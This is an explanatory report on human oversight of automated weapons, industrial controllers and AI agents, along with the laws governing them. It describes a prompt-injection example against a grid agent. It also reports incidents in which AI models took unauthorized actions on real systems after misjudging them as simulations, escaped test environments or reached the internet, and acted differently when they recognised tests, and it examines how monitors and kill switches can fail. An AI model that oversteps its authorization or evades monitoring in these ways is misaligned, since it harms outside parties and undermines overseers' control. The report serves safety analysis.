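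The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they launched a missile. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The missile killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003). *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

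Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had approved the shot. Afterward, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, which gave people a chance to check a target before the system could fire.

On April 2, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby had kept them from firing, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley believes that the missile switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala, CBS News reported.

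The officer had either forgotten the automatic mode or didn't know about it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A Washington Post article reproduced by the AI Incident Database reported that a military investigation blamed operators at two batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold them responsible.

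The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. Scharre identifies the aircraft as an F-16 whose pilot found that the battery's radar had locked onto the plane. The attack destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

The board found three main shortcomings. IFF had performed "very poorly," as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defense systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone." Patriot's operating methods were a poor match for the war. The system was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust its software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

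Even a very accurate weapon can have a high proportion of wrong attacks if nearly everything it detects is friendly. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%.

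Patriot also succeeded at its main task. The board judged that eight of the nine engagements with enemy missiles had succeeded and the ninth probably had, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. It recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, not abandoning it. In a July 2003 briefing, the Army had already advised crews to run Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

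Hawley had warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the risk of hitting something friendly was much lower. Patriot worked in crowded airspace, and its crews were prone to automation bias. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and similar errors still occurred in tests.

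### How far an error can spread

Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous weapon partly by its damage potential, which is the harm it could do after a fault before a person could correct it. This depends on the power of the weapon, its speed, range and ammunition, and the time people need to notice the fault and intervene. For a group of identical weapons with the same fault, the number of wrong attacks is roughly

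wrong attacks = number of weapons × (time to correction / time between attacks)

Suppose faulty software makes a weapon attack a wrong target every 10 seconds, and its operators take 60 seconds to notice and stop it. The weapon makes six wrong attacks. If 50 weapons run the same software, they make 300. The total can't exceed the ammunition they carry, so if each has only four missiles, they make 200.

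Scharre applies this reasoning to four weapons that attack radars. The two drones are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Most wrong attacks by one weapon | How long it can search |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | 1 | About 4.5 minutes, near the intended target |
| Harpy loitering munition | 1 | Over 2.5 hours, across a wide area |
| Drone that needs approval for each attack | 1, if its controller sees the error and refuses further attacks | Many hours, but it attacks only approved targets |
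| Drone that needs no approval | As many as it has missiles | 8 to 24 hours, possibly over thousands of miles |

All four could use the same sensor and make the same mistake, but the consequences would differ. A Harpy can attack only one wrong target, but operators who discover a fault may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air.

Shared software can cause a common-cause failure, like the one that disabled the tank's alarm and trip together. Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 50 crews each have a 1% chance of making one wrong attack on any given day. Together they average 0.5 wrong attacks a day, and rarely make more than two or three on the same day. If software replaces them and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of a fault that causes 300 wrong attacks, the average falls to 0.3 a day, but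 all 300 happen on a single day, about once every three years. An army might accept that trade in a long war, but it would be much harder to accept in a border crisis, when 300 attacks in a minute could start a war.

Scharre argues that Patriot crews limited the damage in 2003 by regaining control after each shoot-down. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept mistaking aircraft for missiles. This is plausible, since Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, but nobody can test it. Damage potential also leaves out the harm that results when a weapon fails to fire. A crew that stops a missile defense because of a suspected fault may leave a base unprotected, so commanders have to weigh that risk against the risk of shooting down friendly aircraft.

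### When both sides automate

When two opposing automatic systems respond to each other's actions, they can form a feedback loop that neither side designed. If each response is stronger than the action that provoked it, a small incident grows. Suppose a mistaken shot leads the other side's weapons to fire two shots within five seconds, and every shot after that provokes two more just as quickly. The sixth response would come within 30 seconds of the mistake and consist of 64 shots. If each side fired only one shot for every two it faced, the exchange would soon stop. These numbers are invented, and real weapons run out of ammunition, but the example shows how little time people might have to find out that the first shot was a mistake.

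Scharre's closest real example comes from the stock market. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10% within minutes. US regulators first blamed an automated program that sold a large block of stock too quickly and set off rapid selling by other programs. Investigators and researchers later disputed this account, and prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. According to most analyses, trading programs at least made the crash worse.

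Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Warring countries have no exchange to impose a pause, and they have good reason to hide how their systems work, which makes unexpected interactions more likely. An enemy who learns how a system reacts can also provoke it deliberately. Scharre was especially concerned about autonomous drones patrolling during a crisis, because one that attacked a legitimate military target at the wrong moment could in effect commit its country to war.

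No publicly known conflict has escalated through an exchange between autonomous weapons. The fear that one could is based on the behavior of the stock market, simple reasoning about feedback, and false alarms in nuclear warning systems.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the extreme case because a launch can't be corrected afterward and leaders have so little time to decide. They may lose the ability to respond if they wait for proof of an attack, but acting on a false warning may start the war they fear.

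On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to headquarters. Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

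It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. His job was to report warnings, not to launch missiles, and Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows how headquarters would have reacted. The danger was still serious because US-Soviet relations were very tense and some Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise would conceal a real attack. Petrov later said that he had been only about 50% sure that the alarm was false.

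Petrov relied on his idea of how a real attack would begin, which the satellites could not provide. Designers could have programmed that idea into a computer as a rule, but only if they had foreseen this kind of false alarm, and an enemy who discovered the rule could exploit it by launching only a few missiles. The case also shows how much may depend on one person, since another officer might have followed the procedure.

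The Soviet Union put a system called Perimeter into service in 1985 so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In the usual account, leaders would activate it during a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and check whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, rockets could fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

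The main dispute is whether anyone had to approve that final step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on Perimeter, said that officers in a protected bunker would decide. Other accounts describe a fully automatic mode. Russia has not published enough detail to settle the question. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely, because leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that it would retaliate if the attack was real. This argument is reasonable for false warnings from satellites. But relying on Perimeter moves the risk to its own sensors and to the people in the bunker, who would have to judge the situation when they knew least about it.

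### The case for autonomous weapons

The strongest argument for letting weapons fire automatically is that people are too slow to stop a large missile attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six. Despite the lessons of 2003, Hawley accepts that defending against such attacks requires extensive automation, and warns that a defense can also fail because operators trust the automation too little.

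Some defenses are fast enough to stop an attack even when a person must approve each shot. The US C-RAM system protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. It tracks incoming rounds and automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire, but an operator checks each target and presses a button before it shoots. Scharre prefers this arrangement whenever time allows, because the machine is better at tracking aircraft and the person can respond to situations its designers did not foresee.

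The most important argument for autonomous weapons in Ukraine is that they resist jamming. A drone that doesn't need a radio link can attack where a remotely controlled one would crash. Autonomy could also help Ukraine's smaller army by letting one person direct many drones. But target lock, where a person chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack, already overcomes much of the jamming problem, so jamming is a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target too.

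The argument for letting a drone choose its own target is stronger when the target is mobile and beyond radio range. But Scharre argued in 2016 that jamming rarely blocks all communication, and that a person in a nearby aircraft could often approve targets over a short-range link. Long flights without contact also give errors more time to develop. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 km by itself could develop a fault and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

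Designers also have to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operators. Scharre describes three options. The drone could attack only targets that people had already approved, as Ukraine's target-lock drones do. It could use limited force to defend itself. Or it could look for new targets without approval. Deliberately cutting the link might make a drone harder to hack, but an enemy could still infect its software during maintenance, and the operators could no longer stop the drone.

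Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes such a mistake. Twenty hours into a battle in Afghanistan in 2009, he authorized his men to fire on a position that snipers, machine gunners and intercepted radio messages all seemed to identify as the enemy's. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded.

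Ramos thinks AI might have prevented this by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he opposes letting it make the decision. In close combat, a child by a roadside may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that software can't judge which. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in simpler surroundings, such as the open ocean or the sky. The Patriot cases suggest the sky isn't always simple, since both errors began when computers misread what was in it.

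Scharre doubts that autonomous weapons aimed at people would be of much military use. Soldiers on foot move so slowly that the time a defender needs to approve a shot makes little difference, and the risk to civilians is higher. Whether such weapons would make fewer errors than soldiers is an open question, because no comparison of their error rates under similar conditions appears to be public.

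### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the document and, in a report carried by NDTV, described a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems."

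The doctrine also warns that relying only on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. It says that the military must avoid depending too heavily on AI without human oversight, and that commanders remain responsible for attacks. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing present practice, so this does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, whose chapter describes the future. But the change would move people from in the loop to on the loop, where they would have to stop a wrong attack in time. The doctrine also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it, which would give them less time to intervene.

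Some targeting experts instead want people to decide whether to fire and AI to check their decisions. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag apparent errors for a person to review.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous machines. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027. The published plans cover its leadership, staffing and legal powers, but not which of its weapons, if any, will choose their own targets.

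## What changes when the controller is a learned AI model?

Engineers can check the water tank's control rule because one of them wrote it. In a learned controller, a computer derives the rule from data. The learned rule may outperform anything an engineer could write, but its behavior is much harder to predict in situations the data did not include. Controllers built on language models are even harder to predict because they compose their own sequences of actions.

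### Rules derived from data

An engineer chooses just one number in the tank's rule, the gain, and can calculate from it how fast the level recovers and how much delay the loop tolerates. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which pass measurements through layers of simple arithmetic with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the network's commands score well. The score may measure how closely the commands match those of a skilled operator. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead tries actions, usually in a simulator, and earns a higher score for better results.

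The designers choose the data and the score but do not state what the controller should do in every situation, so they have no complete specification to test it against. Suppose a network learns to control the tank from a year of working-day records. Customers began drawing an extra 0.02 m³/s at 7:00 each morning, and the operators opened the valve to match. The clock predicted the operators' actions just as accurately as the outflow meter did, so training may produce a network that relies on the clock. On a holiday, when customers get up late, this network lets in 0.02 m³/s too much and the level rises 2 mm a second. If the operators always kept the level close to 4 m, the records contain no examples of correcting a high level, and the network may do nothing about it. The tank then overflows after 500 seconds, as it did with the jammed gauge, even though every instrument works.

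Testing the network on other working days would not expose the fault. Sharma and Pursiainen write that an AI system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically in conditions for which it has no adequate rule. Al-Refai and colleagues describe a common defense, which is to define the conditions the controller is meant for, detect when it has left them and switch to a fallback. This works well when a temperature or speed is outside its usual range, but it would work less well on the holiday morning, when the time, level and outflow are all ordinary and only their combination is new.

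Proving by tests alone that a controller is safe takes a very long time. If it has a chance p of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about

n ≈ 3 / p

To show through testing that a learned controller fails dangerously no more than once in a million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, its designers would need 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years. A thousand copies could accumulate those hours in four months. But the result covers only conditions like those in the tests, and the count starts again if the designers retrain the network.

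Mathematical proof is an alternative for small networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved some safety properties of 300-neuron networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools can handle larger networks, but nobody can yet prove that a large language model will always issue safe commands. A rule such as "never let the level exceed 5 m" is easy to write as a formula, but the property to be proved is hard to state when the inputs are camera images or text. Proving that a car will never hit a pedestrian, for example, first requires a definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image.

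The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with handwritten software, gave patients overdoses, but investigators could trace them to particular errors in the program and correct those errors. A fault in a neural network may be spread over millions of parameters, and retraining can remove it but also change the network's behavior in other situations. Designers accept this because nobody has managed to write adequate rules by hand for some tasks, such as recognizing a cyclist at dusk.

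### Cooling Google's data centers

One of the first learned controllers to run large industrial equipment managed the cooling in Google's data centers. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At first the system only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to carry them out. In 2018 Google let it control the cooling directly.

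Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded combinations if its predictions were too uncertain and chose the most efficient of the rest. The data center's ordinary control system then checked the choice against the operators' limits. Operators could switch the AI off at any time, and the ordinary rules would take over. DeepMind also gave up some savings for safety by confining the system to a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle. By the company's own figures, savings under direct control grew from about 12% at first to about 30% after nine months.

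Server cooling was a relatively safe function to automate. A large cooling plant changes temperature slowly enough for people to respond, and a bad setting is more likely to waste electricity or shut down servers than to injure anyone. The safeguards also didn't require anyone to understand the neural network, because temperature limits apply in the same way whatever produced the command.

In 2022 DeepMind reported live tests with the equipment maker Trane at two commercial buildings, where a later version saved about 9% and 13%. The same year, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne described a controller for an experimental fusion device. It adjusted the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second to hold the plasma in shape, far too fast for a person to supervise. It was trained entirely in a simulator and worked on the real device without further training.

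That success depended on well-understood physics. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a persistent "reality gap" between simulations and the physical world, which can lead to accidents when a robot encounters conditions that its training did not reproduce. For example, a humanoid robot might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide off. A simulator can include a tilted table only if its designers think to add one.

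### Agents that choose their own steps

The cooling system could change only a fixed list of settings. With an agent built on a language model, a person sets a goal in ordinary language, and a surrounding program gives the model tools, such as a database search, a simulator or a function that opens a circuit breaker. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next request. This is a feedback loop, but the controller selects what to measure at each turn as well as what to do.

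Agents can create new sequences of actions and change tactics while they work, which Al-Refai and colleagues identify as the main difference from traditional automation. Designers can't review every sequence beforehand, because even with only 20 possible actions there are about 10 trillion possible ten-step plans. Errors can also accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time.

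Language models also take instructions and information through the same channel, so an attacker can hide a command in a document that the agent reads. This is called prompt injection. Rafy, an electrical engineer at West Virginia University, imagines a tampered work order that tells a grid agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The wording isn't obviously harmful and the resulting command is correctly formatted, but carrying it out could overload other lines or cut off part of the network. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that safety checks on text don't establish whether a robot's action is physically safe.

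### Checks on grid agents

Several recent designs therefore use a conventional grid simulation to check the agent's work. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes one called GridDebugAgent. It looks for the cause of a problem in a simulated network, applies a correction and recalculates the power flows, repeating these steps for up to 50 rounds until the network is secure. In one example, it disconnects a line, finds that the voltage is now too high in two places, and lowers the generators' voltage settings.

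Acting first and checking afterward is harmless in a simulation, but on a real grid, high voltage could already have disconnected power plants by the time of the check. *Grid-Agent* (2025) adds a check before each action. After the action, another program examines whether it solved the problem without creating a new one, and if the grid is no better off, the system restores the earlier state. All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the network, where the rollback is perfect because a computer can restore every number. On a real grid, engineers can reclose a breaker, but that doesn't restart the generators that shut down in the meantime.

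*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a form of runtime assurance that puts a simulation between the agent and the grid equipment, so the agent has no direct access to the controls. When the agent proposes a command, the system checks its format and then applies it to a model of the grid's current state. The system calculates whether the network would stay connected, whether any line or generator would exceed its limit, and whether too many customers would lose power. For a small network, this calculation takes less than a millisecond. If the command passes, it goes through. Otherwise, the system blocks it, lists the limits it would have broken, and refers the matter to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

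Rafy tested it on a standard model grid with five generators and 20 lines. The proposals came from a random generator instead of a language model, so the test doesn't measure how often an AI would propose something dangerous. In 500 simulated attacks, the random generator produced 421 unsafe commands.

| Check | Unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Correct format | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 210 |
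| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The score was perfect because Rafy used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them, so the result shows that the software does what its designer intended. A second experiment introduced errors into the model. When actual demand at each point differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the system accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less power than the model assumed, it accepted 30%. The errors in demand were random and partly canceled out, while the errors in line capacity all made commands look safer than they were, which probably explains much of the difference.

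Engineers could allow for the second kind of error by entering lower line ratings, but the check would then reject some safe commands. Other omissions need a better model. The simplified calculation leaves out voltage and reactive power, so it would not have detected the cascade that blacked out Spain and Portugal. It also doesn't test whether the grid could survive the next failure. A limited physical check is still better than none. Rafy found no reported explicit check of each command's physical effects for three of four earlier grid agents that could execute commands.

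### A false picture of the surroundings

A physical check like Rafy's assumes that someone knows which system the agent is connected to. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models took unauthorized actions on real outside computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

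The fault resembles the tank's jammed gauge, although no physical equipment was involved. A controller acted on a false picture of the outside world, and its actions were harmful but would have been harmless had the picture been accurate. Unlike the tank's control rule, which cannot use evidence that its gauge has jammed, the Claude models had a good deal of evidence that their surroundings were real and could interpret it, yet they mostly carried on.

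Anthropic traced this to two problems. It uses "biased reasoning" to mean interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness" to mean pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the evidence in the record and reran the model from various points. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognize a real system.

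The other models made different mistakes. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica of it. It eventually recognized the mistake and stopped, though in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Better information about what it was authorized to do would therefore have helped Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5.

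One of Anthropic's newer monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the program to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These rates are hard to interpret because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns of the opposite error, in which tests miss dangerous abilities. AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and such abilities may go undetected if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.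 Tests of a physical controller have little value if the controller behaves differently when it believes the equipment is real.

Anthropic has investigated its own products here, and the research organization METR has agreed to conduct an independent inquiry. The company found no sign that the models concealed evidence or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening.

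### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

OpenAI can now halt its research models centrally through Control Room, a system it introduced in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job has its own ID, and the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a halt order, Control Room refuses further requests. The job can take up to 35 seconds to stop, because the servers temporarily store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. The halt doesn't depend on the job's own code, which gives it some of the independence of a separate safety trip.

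Those 35 seconds cover only the action in the response-time inequality. Detection and decision come first and have taken much longer. In September 2026, a research model in training reached the live internet through a gap in its restrictions. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

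The table applies these response times to physical events described earlier, as if an AI controller had caused each event and stopping the controller would have prevented the harm. The third column gives the latest time, counted from the start of the event, at which someone could order a 35-second halt. The last column assumes that detection and the start of a review take 18 minutes, as they did in September, and that the reviewer orders the halt immediately.

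| Event | Time to harm | Latest time for halt order | In time after 18 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid frequency falls to 49 Hz | 4 seconds | Already too late | No |
| Spain's final voltage climb | 79 seconds | 44 seconds | No |
| Tank with mistyped setpoint | 90 seconds | 55 seconds | No |
| Tank with jammed gauge | 500 seconds | 465 seconds | No |
| Ohio, from first major line failure to uncontrolled spread | About 60 minutes | About 59 minutes | Yes |

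OpenAI built Control Room for research computers, where there is often more time to respond. When it replayed its July incident, in which agents escaped a test environment, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into an outside company's systems. A response within an hour would have come well before the break-in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes response targets the company had set itself in August. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. These targets allow a response to take an hour, which is about as long as the Ohio blackout took to spread out of control.

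Stopping the model may also leave the process in a dangerous state. Suppose the tank's AI controller has opened the valve so far that 0.1 m³/s more flows in than out. The water rises 1 cm a second, or 35 cm in the 35 seconds before the halt takes effect. If the valve then stays in that position, the water keeps rising. A backup, such as the simple controller in Simplex, would need to take over when the model is halted.

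Control Room refuses every request if it breaks down. This is sensible for a research job, because a model that produces no output is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection besides the halt. The company says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the restricted environment. Restricting what a model can reach has an advantage over stopping it, because the restriction works before anyone has detected a problem. The industrial equivalent is a valve that can't open far enough to flood the tank quickly.

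### Waymo's driverless cars

The best evidence that a largely learned controller can safely perform a dangerous function comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million miles of driving through June and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is large and is based on far more driving than anyone does in a lifetime.

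Deaths are too rare to compare in the same way. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. That rate would mean about three deaths over Waymo's distance, and a difference of one or two could easily be chance. An average over many ordinary trips is also weak evidence of how the cars perform in unusual conditions.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

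A Waymo car carries passengers without a safety driver, but when its software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees the camera images and can answer or suggest a path. The software continues to do the driving. A worker might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a car moving at 30 meters a second covers 300 meters in that time, so this support can't prevent a sudden collision. It is more useful when the car has already slowed or stopped, for example behind a badly parked truck, and the worker can judge whether it may pass.

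Remote support also depends on the car's software recognizing that it needs help, a challenge Dietterich identified in mixed autonomy. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one will not request help. Remote workers can also receive too many requests at once. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through thousands of intersections where the traffic lights were out, but many requested confirmation from a person first. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams. A single failure had increased the demand for help throughout the fleet, much as the accident at Three Mile Island set off more alarms in its first minutes than the operators could handle.

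Waymo reviews its driving data over days or weeks. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed backward at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both cars had mispredicted how the truck would move. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo corrected the software across its fleet within about a month. Because the cars ran identical software, they made the same error, but one correction could also fix every car, which is impossible with human drivers.

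This kind of review can't undo the first accident, and it works only if someone notices the problem and the correction succeeds. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since August, including several times after the company updated its software. The evidence came from the district's cameras on the buses, which shared no sensors or software with the cars.

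## What do laws and standards require before a dangerous function runs on its own?

Most rules require that people be able to oversee a dangerous function, and few forbid it from running fully automatically. The rules are fairly specific about what the overseer must be able to see and switch off, but vague about how much time the overseer must have. Weapons and civilian equipment fall under separate rules. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest civilian law, exempts military uses.

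### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. Its revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The original definition, which the Federation of American Scientists published at the time, had "a human operator," but the change makes little difference because the revision defines an operator as a person.

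The definition of an autonomous weapon covers weapons that an operator can override (a person "on the loop") as well as those that no operator can (a person "out of the loop"). A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The operator could select a particular formation of tanks, for example, but not every tank of a certain model.

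The directive bans neither kind, but it requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." US officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term. A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon, and does not have to watch the attack.

Some autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval by senior officials, one before formal development and one before use in the field. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its operators intend, and that if it can't, it stops or requests instructions. Before fielding, they also look for realistic tests, trained operators, a legal review,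 and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. A substantial change to its algorithms or targets requires a new review.

Many weapons are exempt. A new weapon of each kind below would probably fare as follows:

| Weapon | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that locks onto a target its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
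| Automatic gun defending a crewed ship from missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a staffed base | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Loitering munition that finds its own targets | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |

The directive requires all the weapons it covers to have clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions off, which give operators some information and authority. Only its definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to act in time, stopping an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." A weapon without such supervision can still pass the senior review. Supervised weapons are exempt from that review for uses that include defense against sudden or massed attacks, when a supervisor has the least time to intervene. The Patriot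 that killed a US Navy pilot in 2003 was in automatic mode, and a new system used in the same way could avoid the review.

The directive also calls for a "monitoring regime" to detect changes in a weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. This is closer to periodic inspection than to watching an attack as it happens.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. No weapon was known to have gone through one, according to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). Pentagon officials declined to comment on individual weapons in January 2023, and again when DefenseScoop (2023) asked that September. Human Rights Watch called the revised directive an inadequate response to the risks. Experts saw the directive as a go-ahead for the industry, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). The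 deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress has since required the department to report any waiver.

### The order to update the directive

In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update it and required the department to review it every year. The deadline passed in September, but no new text was public by early December. The secretary must notify Congress's defense committees within 30 days of any change, so they may learn of a revision before the public does.

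The memorandum favors faster adoption of AI but requires systems to be reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. This definition covers information and authority but doesn't require correction before harm occurs.

The order also requires the government to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which US forces depend. A supplier therefore could not keep the kind of power over such a system that OpenAI has to halt its research models. This restriction protects the military chain of command but rules out one possible independent check.

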